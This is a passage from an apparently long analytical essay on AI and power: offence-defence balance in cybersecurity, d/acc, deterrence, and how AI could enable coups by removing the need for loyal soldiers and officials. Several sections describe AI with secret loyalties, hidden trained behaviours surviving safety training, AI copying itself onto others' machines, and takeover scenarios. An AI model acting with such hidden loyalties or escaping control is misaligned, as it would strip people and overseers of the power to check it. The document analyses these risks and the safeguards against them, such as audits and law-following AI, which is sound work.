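| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Later, the defender has repaired so many that the attacker keeps finding flaws that have already been fixed. A defender who finds and fixes every flaw is safe even from an attacker with twice the resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasions, where an army that can strongly defend every part of the front leaves no weak point for the enemy to concentrate on.

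For simplicity, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that finding flaws gets no harder for either side until none are left, and that the defender repairs each flaw as soon as he finds it. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. But if both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender if he searches first.

More spending does not end up favouring defence in every kind of conflict. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of 10 will get through, or 200 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think drones might defend better because they can hover, coordinate closely and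 attack several targets in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Results since 2025 suggest that AI can bring some software close to the bottom of the table. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about 152 dollars a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

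Google reported two months later that its repair system, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). People still reviewed every fix before Google submitted it.

For a while, AI seemed better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. In several hundred attempts, the model turned flaws into working attacks only twice. In April, Anthropic repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and counted 181 working attacks, which largely closed the gap that had favoured defenders.

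Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and gave early access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Mozilla said that one Firefox release that month fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

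In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, early access lets the defender find more flaws while the number the attacker finds stays the same. If the defender goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 90 before the attacker catches up, the attacker gets 9 flaws, instead of the 25 he would have had when both could find 50. The benefit depends on the lead lasting long enough, which is uncertain when other developers and open-weight models are not far behind. Early access also lets a private company choose whose software gets repaired first.

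Checking and repairing flaws may now take longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos Preview, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers who have to check each report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, partly because fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports had described a real security flaw and many were AI-written nonsense. Yet researchers who used AI tools carefully had helped him fix about 50 bugs.

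A repair also does nothing until users install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only 54 per cent of flaws in firewalls and similar devices over the year, with a median time of 32 days. The security company VulnCheck studied flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2025 and found that attackers had used about a third of them on or before the day they became public. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, and AI makes this comparison faster.

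AI probably helps well-staffed developers whose products, like Firefox, update themselves, and their users benefit without doing anything. It may at the same time leave others worse off, such as a small hospital with old equipment that nobody updates. The hospital faces attackers with better tools, and its suppliers may no longer exist.

### Protection without a guardian

Many security technologies create a new authority, as Bostrom's surveillance would. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for developing ones that do not. He called this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. The aim is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and to focus less on controlling everyone who might attack.

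Buterin's examples include better ventilation and vaccines against disease, programs that a computer can prove free of certain flaws, and systems that let people with different politics rate the accuracy of online claims. He also points to Switzerland, which survived as a decentralised country partly because its mountains made it hard to invade.

Encryption is the best example in support of d/acc. Adding one digit to a binary key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try and adds almost no work for the user. About 20 more digits therefore offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's compute (2^20 is slightly over a million). Few other defences let an individual withstand a government's greater resources with so little effort. The government can still look for a flaw in the person's phone or order the person to unlock it.

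The main objection is that d/acc has to defend against every catastrophic technology, whereas attackers need only one to succeed. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, make this point about AI systems capable of taking over the world. They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, which can be very effective together. If three independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one in a thousand gets through all three. But layers help only against attacks that have to pass through them. If five separate routes to catastrophe each have a defence with a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

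Barten and Martin add that defenders have to obey the law. A security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little elsewhere, and police can usually act only after somebody has broken a law in their jurisdiction. An AI system that ignores the law can steal money and copy itself onto other people's machines. Obeying the law also gives defenders some advantages, such as public trust, lawful access to money and help from the authorities.

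Buterin accepts that defence may not always be enough. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested making AI users and developers legally liable for harm, as well as the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking. As a fallback, he proposed a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. This would give people time to prepare, but it would need the kind of central control that d/acc was meant to avoid.

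### Making attackers afraid of being caught

After the Irish Republican Army failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in a Brighton hotel in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while her government had to be lucky always. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. In 2009 Richard Bejtlich described the reverse, an "intruder's dilemma", and others have since written of an "attacker's dilemma". An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to avoid every mistake, because the defender needs to notice only one.

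By 2026 people working on international AI agreements were using this argument against the view that rivals without a common ruler must strike first. An attack is unattractive if the attacker expects to be caught and punished. Let G be what he gains if nobody catches him, L what he loses if somebody does, and q the chance of being caught. The attack pays only if

(1 − q)G > qL

If an attacker would gain 1 million and could lose 4 million, a 20 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter him. Defenders can reach that figure even if they are unlikely to notice any single step. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed, there is a 33 per cent chance that somebody notices at least one.

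Each accomplice makes a plot more likely to be discovered, because any of them may talk. If each of ten accomplices independently has a 3 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent. This makes large conspiracies easier to deter than small ones. AI agents could replace the accomplices and so remove this protection for the public, unless a company that hosts the agents notices the plot.

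Punishment also requires someone able to impose it. Countries have no common ruler, but victims and their allies can punish an attacker themselves, for example through sanctions or retaliation. An individual who discovers that a government has broken into his phone usually can't punish it. Detection therefore protects the weak mainly when someone stronger is willing to act on their complaint.

Deterrence also fails against attackers who would act even if they expected to die, such as those in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Detection can still help against them, but only if it comes early enough for somebody to intervene.

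A superintelligent AI, one much better than people at almost all mental work, might escape retaliation for an attack, as might a person who controlled one. Such an attacker could build hidden factories underground or in space, keep copies of the AI in many places and use a weapon nobody had foreseen. Seth Herd, in a comment on Barten and Martin's essay, argues that defences of the kind Buterin proposes apply to AI of roughly human ability, but not to systems that can invent and plan far better than people. He thinks these defences are a stopgap that could add months or years of safety, but might be crucial in that time.

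The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the attacker is. Defenders with nearly as capable systems may find the factories or foresee the weapon, but if only the attacker has such a system, its first move might leave nobody able to respond. This is the same question as whether a small AI lead grows into dominance, which evidence about today's hackers cannot answer.

### Who has to pay for defence?

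Even where defence has the advantage, a person may be unable to buy it alone:

| Kind of attack | What an individual can buy | What others have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| On computers | Backups, a password manager, a device that still gets updates | Repairs to software, security at banks, hospitals and power companies |
| Biological | Masks, air filters, some stored food | Early detection, vaccines, checks on orders for DNA |
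| Physical | Locks, cameras, a shelter | Police, air defence, spare cables and transformers |

Defence against *attacks on computers* is the cheapest kind to share. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, sending the fix to another million users costs almost nothing, so a poor user can have the same protection as a rich one. An AI assistant could also help someone without technical knowledge recognise a fraudulent message or set up a phone safely. But customers can't fix flaws in their bank's computers, and when an attacker breaks in, careful customers lose their data along with careless ones.

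*Biological defence* is slower and depends more on collective action. A good mask protects against many airborne diseases at low cost, but only if people know they need it, and they have to take it off to eat. In the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in December. AI may speed up vaccine design, but companies still have to test vaccines and manufacture billions of doses.

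Companies that sell DNA can stop some attacks earlier by checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the checking software often missed them. They had told the software's suppliers before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Warning the suppliers first resembles giving software defenders early access, but the update doesn't help if a seller never checks orders, and such sellers put everyone else at risk.

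The cost of *physical defence* depends heavily on what the defender uses. Russia's long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while one missile for the American Patriot air-defence system costs several million. Ukraine has therefore developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, so a successful interception can cost less than the attacking drone. These interceptors still need radar operators and trained crews on duty every night. An individual with one interceptor would have little chance of launching it in time, and a million homes cannot share one interceptor the way a million users share a software repair.

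## Ruling without followers: when AI replaces soldiers, officials and workers

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. No dictator can patrol a capital, assess millions of tax bills or run the power stations alone, so he has to keep the people who do these jobs willing to do them. This limits what a government can do, because the soldiers who defend a city can refuse to fire on its residents. AI that did the work and always obeyed would remove this limit.

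### Keeping supporters loyal

Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler has to give in return for support. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The article *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader always has rivals, so he has to give coalition members just enough that they wouldn't do better by joining a rival, as a speaker explains in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*.

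The size of a ruler's coalition affects how he rewards its members. Suppose he has 100 million dollars to spend. If he needs the support of 100 generals, he can give each of them a million. If he needs a million voters, he can give each of them only 100 dollars, and he would win more support by spending the money on clean water worth 500 dollars to each person. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will provide public goods and leaders with small ones will make private payments to their supporters.

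A supporter who deserts also risks being dropped by the rival after the rival wins. In the simplest version of the theory, his chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the number of possible supporters. If the ruler needs 100 supporters out of a possible 10,000, a deserter has a 1 per cent chance of keeping his privileges, so he will probably stay loyal even if the pay is poor. If the ruler needs 5,000, the chance is 50 per cent.

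If AI replaced 90 of the 100 supporters, the remaining ten would be easier to replace and would have to accept less. If it replaced all of them, the ruler would not need to pay anyone. However, the theory's statistical support is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the effects credited to coalition size disappear once researchers control properly for democracy.

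### When soldiers stop obeying

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after his announcement. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited this outcome partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

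The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied how often ordinary people can bring down a government by refusing to cooperate. They collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or liberate a territory between 1900 and 2006, according to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones.

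Their main explanation is that peaceful movements attract more participants, because few people are eager to risk death. Peace Magazine notes that police and soldiers are also less likely to shoot at unarmed crowds. Members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and a third of the successful violent ones. The comparison may make nonviolence look more effective than it is, since people may choose peaceful methods where they already expect the government to give in, and the data may leave out movements that the police crush at the start.

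Revolutions, both nonviolent and violent, have become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent ones and 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded, according to Chenoweth's later figures in Peace Magazine. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) attributes the decline of nonviolent resistance partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements. Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists some methods Chenoweth thinks governments have improved, such as securing the loyalty of elites and infiltrating and dividing the opposition. It also mentions inexperienced organisers and the growing share of mostly peaceful movements with a violent fringe.

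Greater brutality does not seem to be the main cause of the decline. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings of peaceful movements have become rarer. The decline began well before governments had anything like current AI, so AI cannot have caused it, but could make it worse.

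Human soldiers restrain rulers partly because they might overthrow them, but soldiers who abandon a ruler don't necessarily hand power to protesters. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* includes the fall of Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 among the dramatic results of that year's protests. Generals removed him, and in 2021 they seized full power. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit announced that it would not shoot at protesters, the president fled, and a colonel from the unit took his place.

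### AI that obeys one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what would happen if a ruler no longer needed human soldiers, who can refuse orders. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy using AI that is better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

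The simplest danger is AI with a *singular loyalty*, which follows one person's orders even when they break the law. A leader might get such systems openly. Armed forces already expect weapons to do what their operators tell them, and a president who is formally commander-in-chief can argue that military robots should obey him. Commanders may also be reluctant to let a machine decide whether an order is legal.

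An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company who has replaced his staff with obedient AI. He could tell these systems to build a secretly loyal successor, which would pass the loyalty on to later systems, including some that the army buys. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden behaviour into a model and showed that the behaviour could survive standard safety training. But the researchers knew what to look for, and Davidson and colleagues say that the deceptions developers could train at the time of their report were basic and easy to discover.

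*Exclusive access* to advanced AI would help a plotter even if no government had bought robots. A few organisations already own most of the computing power for AI, and their leaders could reserve the strongest systems for themselves, citing security. Once AI can do AI research, they would not need to show those systems even to human researchers. A plotter could then hack into the army's machines, or design and build weapons with few people knowing. Using AI only for political advice would need much less new technology.

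### A takeover, step by step

Whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect one another to do. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that most soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe it has already won, even if most of them would have preferred the old government.

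Davidson describes how a president could use AI to avoid this uncertainty. In his scenario, tension with a foreign rival gives the government a reason to deploy military robots quickly. The president insists that they follow his orders, as earlier weapons did. Critics point out that he could use them in a coup, but he has already punished people who opposed him, and he gets his way.

He doesn't have to announce anything. He ignores a court ruling, then a law. When people protest, police officers or soldiers might refuse to clear the streets, but the robots clear them, probably without killing anyone, because he still wants to look legitimate. Officials who object lose their jobs to AI systems. Eventually everyone can see that nobody can stop him, although no single day was obviously the day of the coup.

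Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if countries race to build superintelligent AI, a system able to defeat foreign rivals would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home. Racing would require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who those people were.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He reached it roughly by assuming that two of the necessary steps each have a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent for both. He wondered whether the real figure should be higher, because a president and a company could each attempt a coup. The estimate is one researcher's judgement and cannot be checked against past cases.

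### Fewer people who might talk

Large plots would gain the most secrecy from replacing accomplices with AI. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that n people keep it secret is 0.99^n:

| People who know | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Plotters know this, so they usually tell only a small core and give everyone else orders at the last moment. Those people may then refuse. If a coup needs 20 unit commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is only 12 per cent. Robots under one person's command would remove this problem too.

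AI systems could instead be built to report a plot. Davidson and colleagues recommend that they alert several independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. This gives more protection if copies of a system act independently. If each of 500 copies has a separate 1 per cent chance of reporting, they are as likely to expose the plot as 500 human accomplices who each have the same chance. But copies of one model tend to behave alike. If there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them report and a 99 per cent chance that none do, they are no more likely to expose the plot than one such accomplice.

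### Rulers who live off AI

A ruler also depends on civilians, because their work pays for the government. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could end this dependence too. They assume that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools and roads, and a company that needs programmers has to pay them well.

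If AI does most work more cheaply than people, the money will come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and the economic reason to invest in people will disappear. Drago and Laine don't think jobs that only humans can do would solve this problem. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

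The change would also weaken strikes. Suppose taxes on people's work and spending supply 80 of a government's 100 units of revenue. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40 units. If those taxes supply only 10 units and AI companies pay the other 90, the same strike costs it 5 units.

Some countries already live mainly off a resource instead of taxing their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine put oil's share of government revenue at about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries' revenue starts to look like that of the oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states have a reason to develop other industries in case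 their wells run dry, while AI will not run out.

### Is there a resource curse?

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor around 1970 and later had similar resource income per person. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the money, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

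Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, since rulers who fear an uprising provide welfare to prevent one. Norway, by contrast, avoided the resource curse because it had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

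Other researchers question whether oil causes dictatorship at all. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800, and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to harm democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2008 that dependence on oil may be a result of bad government rather than its cause, because other industries may fail to develop in a badly run country.

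If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI revenue on a ruler's power depends mainly on who controls the money. A president who can direct it himself is in much the same position as Obiang. If private companies earn it, the government has to tax them, and the companies can bargain. The ruler would then depend less on millions of workers and more on a few executives, a much smaller winning coalition in selectorate theory.

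Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because better surveillance could reveal a conspiracy early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. A ruler who bought people off could also return to repression later. 80,000 Hours considers the more hopeful possibility that a perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to silence or torture critics, and might be so rich that making everyone comfortable would cost him very little. But people who live well only because a ruler is generous have no way to make him continue.

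### Cameras in place of informers

Surveillance used to need many people, because someone had to open the mail and listen to the recordings. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million, roughly one for every 176 people, and relied on an even larger number of informers.

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local protests with government contracts from the 2010s. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protests, they looked at what happened in weather that normally encourages them. Such weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that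 had bought less.

They also found that companies with these contracts later developed more software, including for commercial customers. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better AI, which could in turn aid repression.

The study does not show that cameras can replace a police force. Someone still had to visit or arrest the people the system identified, and the researchers measured local unrest rather than a movement that threatened the government. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities despite the cameras. Police later traced some participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

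Language models can also read and summarise what people write. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request does not show whether anyone built the system.

In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described how Iran used drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to find women without headscarves. Many women in Tehran still went without headscarves, so finding people who break a rule is evidently not enough to make everyone follow it. Democracies use similar tools. American immigration officers began identifying people with a facial-recognition phone app in 2025. Illinois and Chicago challenged the practice in court in January 2026, a kind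 of check that people in Iran lack.

### Robots on the battlefield

Military automation has gone furthest in Ukraine. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and the soldiers in it using only drones and ground robots. Later that year, a Ukrainian unit reported that a ground robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days.

People steered these machines from a distance, though, and crews had to reload and service the gun robot about every two days. The robots replaced the soldiers in most danger, but the operators and crews could still have refused an order. No similar machine has yet replaced the soldiers a president would need to search buildings, detain people and control crowds while occupying his own capital.

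One of the strongest objections to the idea of ruling without followers is that robots need batteries, spare parts, ammunition and repairs, and the people who provide them can stop work. But a coup may need only a few battalions for a few days, too short a time for a shortage of spare parts to matter much. Davidson and colleagues also assume that AI will eventually do physical work, including running the factories.

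Until then, a ruler with a robot army would depend on technicians instead of infantry. There would be fewer of them, so he could pay them well and watch them closely. But each would be harder to replace than a conscript, and a technician who wanted to resist could damage a thousand machines at once. The ruler would still need a winning coalition, though a much smaller one.

### Why the other powerful people might not stop it

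Most generals, judges, billionaires and party leaders would lose badly if one person took all the power, so they have a strong reason to unite against him. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, three weaker players expel a stronger one in this way. 80,000 Hours considers this incentive to unite one of the main reasons for hope, and adds that democracies also have voters and journalists who will fight to keep their influence.

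Its reply is that people can act together only if they know what is happening. A company may hide what its best system can do, and events may move too fast for people without such a system to follow. The AI advisers people consult may also favour the company that built them. In Singh's account of coups, even if nearly every officer opposes the plotter, each may stay silent because he thinks the others support the plotter. Someone who controls the army's AI advice could tell every officer at once that the others do.

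Warnings about the danger can also increase it, because factions that each expect another to seize power with AI have a reason to try first. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests working on measures that are of little use to a plotter, such as audits, rather than publishing detailed descriptions of how a takeover might work.

Fear of the AI itself could deter plotters. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI had secret aims of its own. An executive with a comfortable life might not risk even a 5 per cent chance of being overthrown by his own system. Davidson answered that a company willing to sell the system has already accepted most of that risk, and that its internal tests may be good enough to reassure it. But he agreed that a company that was really worried about the system would be slower to put it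 into the army, which would make a coup harder.

### Rival developers

Competition between AI companies could make secret loyalties much less useful. Davidson thinks two independent developers would be enough to provide many of the benefits of competition, because each could examine the other's systems. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the ability to shut it down. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, and the two chances were independent, there would be a 1 per cent chance that both had one. Even then, the two systems might serve different people.

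Having rival companies check each other's AI systems works only if the companies are about equally capable. If one company is far ahead, the others may not understand its systems well enough to find problems, and armies may buy nearly everything from it. Weapons designed by the same AI could also share flaws, so a hacker might disable many of them at once.

Rivals offer less protection against a president who demands obedience openly. The government owns the robots and chooses their software, so outsiders cannot substitute a different AI. The opposition may have equally capable AI advisers, but those advisers have no legal authority to give orders.

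Davidson thinks a company that plans a coup faces more technical obstacles than a president does. An army uses hundreds of different systems, and a hidden loyalty would have to survive in enough of them. It would also have to go undetected by tests that nobody has invented yet, since someone might examine an old copy of the model years later.

### AI that follows the law

Developers could instead train AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide now. An AI system might even refuse such orders more reliably than a frightened young conscript.

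AI that obeys the law would give less protection against a leader who changes the law first. Davidson thinks established democracies have been more vulnerable to gradual takeovers than to military coups. In Venezuela and Hungary, elected leaders removed checks on their power over years, often by passing laws and appointing loyal judges. AI that obeyed every valid law would have helped them. It might also follow an order that nobody had thought to forbid. The American constitution, for example, makes the president commander-in-chief but contains no rules about robot armies.

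Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI could enforce the law too well. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and such changes might be impossible in a world where every machine upheld existing law. Davidson admitted that he had not thought enough about this, but suggested that AI could follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court would give if the judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to cover the case where judges join the coup, but it also requires the AI to decide whether the judges are acting in good faith.

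Today each soldier and official answers such questions separately, often at the last moment. Once machines replace them, developers and governments will already have decided the answers, possibly without realising it.

### Dividing control

Davidson and colleagues propose several ways to keep any one person from controlling enough AI to seize power. Junior officers could each command a small group of robots, so a general would still need human subordinates. Alternatively, any order to a large group could require approval from several officials. If three officials each have a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an illegal order, the chance that all three agree is 0.8 per cent, provided the leader can't choose them. The researchers also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, and that each should have an off-switch that doesn't depend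 on its AI.

Inside AI companies, different teams could control different stages of development, and outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Auditors may therefore need much more access than companies usually give outsiders, and a real plotter would try harder to hide the evidence.

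Each safeguard has a drawback. Robots that wait for three approvals may lose to enemy robots that don't. Sharing a powerful hacking system with legislators and auditors stops one person from controlling it alone, but gives thieves and spies more places to steal it from. According to 80,000 Hours, closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for the government to do so.

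A leader could also remove the safeguards before acting. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if an easy chance appeared, so even a removable obstacle may prevent some attempts. They add that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a dispute in February 2026 showed that it can punish the supplier and buy from a competitor. The US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, and the company refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI, which said its own agreement contained similar protections, signed a contract with the department. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains a government only if the other suppliers also refuse, or if courts and legislators protect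 the supplier that refuses.

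## The cost of acting together

AI companies could limit what governments do with their systems if they all refused the same uses, but each can gain by signing a contract that another has turned down. People who want to resist a ruler have a similar problem, because each is safer if the others take the risks. Both groups face coordination costs, which are the resources needed to find partners, agree terms, and monitor and enforce agreements. AI could lower these costs for everyone, but it might lower them more inside large organisations than between independent people.

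### Why large groups often fail to act

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups fail more often than small ones. Suppose a night watchman costs a village £1,000 a month and prevents £5,000 in burglary losses. If the village has four households, each saves £1,250, so any one of them would gain even if it paid the whole wage. If it has 1,000 households, each saves only £5, and none will pay the wage alone.

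The households could each give £1, but one household's pound rarely determines whether the village gets a watchman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* puts it, if the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's payment won't make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can enjoy it without paying.

In the encyclopedia entry *Collective action*, Olson (2008) writes that small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributes. He also describes an "exploitation of the great by the small". If one landowner owns half the property in a village and a watchman would save him £2,500 a month, he will hire the watchman himself, while his 999 neighbours pay nothing.

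Group size alone does not determine whether people can act together. A bigger group is more likely to include a few rich or dedicated people who can do the work for everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also found many communities that had managed shared forests, pastures and fisheries for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves.

Software can help by collecting conditional pledges, which take effect only if enough people sign. If the village's plan needs all 1,000 households to pledge £1, each household knows that the plan depends on its signature, and it pays £1 to gain £5. But a single household that refuses or is away blocks the plan. If 900 pledges of £1.12 are enough, the plan can go ahead without some households, but a household that expects 900 others to sign can benefit without paying. AI agents could collect the pledges in seconds, but this would not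 remove the temptation to let others pay.

### Why organisations stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people form firms, rather than buying every task from one another on the market, because using a market has costs of its own. A firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task outside.

Suppose that finding, negotiating with and checking an outside supplier costs M = £50 per task, whatever the firm's size. Organising tasks inside the firm gets harder as it grows, because managers lose track of what is going on, so let the nth task cost k × n, with k at £0.10. The first task costs 10 pence to organise and the 500th costs £50. The firm therefore stops at

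n = M/k = 500 tasks

Lower market costs make firms smaller, and lower internal costs make them larger. Hammond applies the same reasoning to the size of governments.

A bakery that wants someone to deliver its bread has four kinds of cost: finding a driver, agreeing a price, checking that the bread arrives on time, and acting if it does not. AI can probably help most with finding a driver and bargaining, which consist largely of reading, writing and comparing. Monitoring also needs sensors or access to records. Enforcement needs somebody who can make the driver pay, however well an AI negotiates.

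### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Enforcement matters most under anarchy, where no court can make the parties keep their word. Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth $20 trillion. Both believe that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. On average, A would gain $17 trillion from a war and B would gain $1 trillion.

They could instead draw lots at the same odds, with nine slips for A and one for B, and save $1 trillion each. But if they draw B's slip, A can still attack, and its expected gain from attacking is still $17 trillion. A's chance of getting the territory is then

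0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

B's chance of losing rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent, and its expected gain falls from $1 trillion to $0.1 trillion. B therefore does better by fighting at once than by drawing lots, even though both countries would prefer to draw lots if A had to respect the result.

A could put down a deposit that it would lose if it attacked. The deposit would have to exceed $17 trillion, and whoever held it would have to be safe from A. B could also surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in control.

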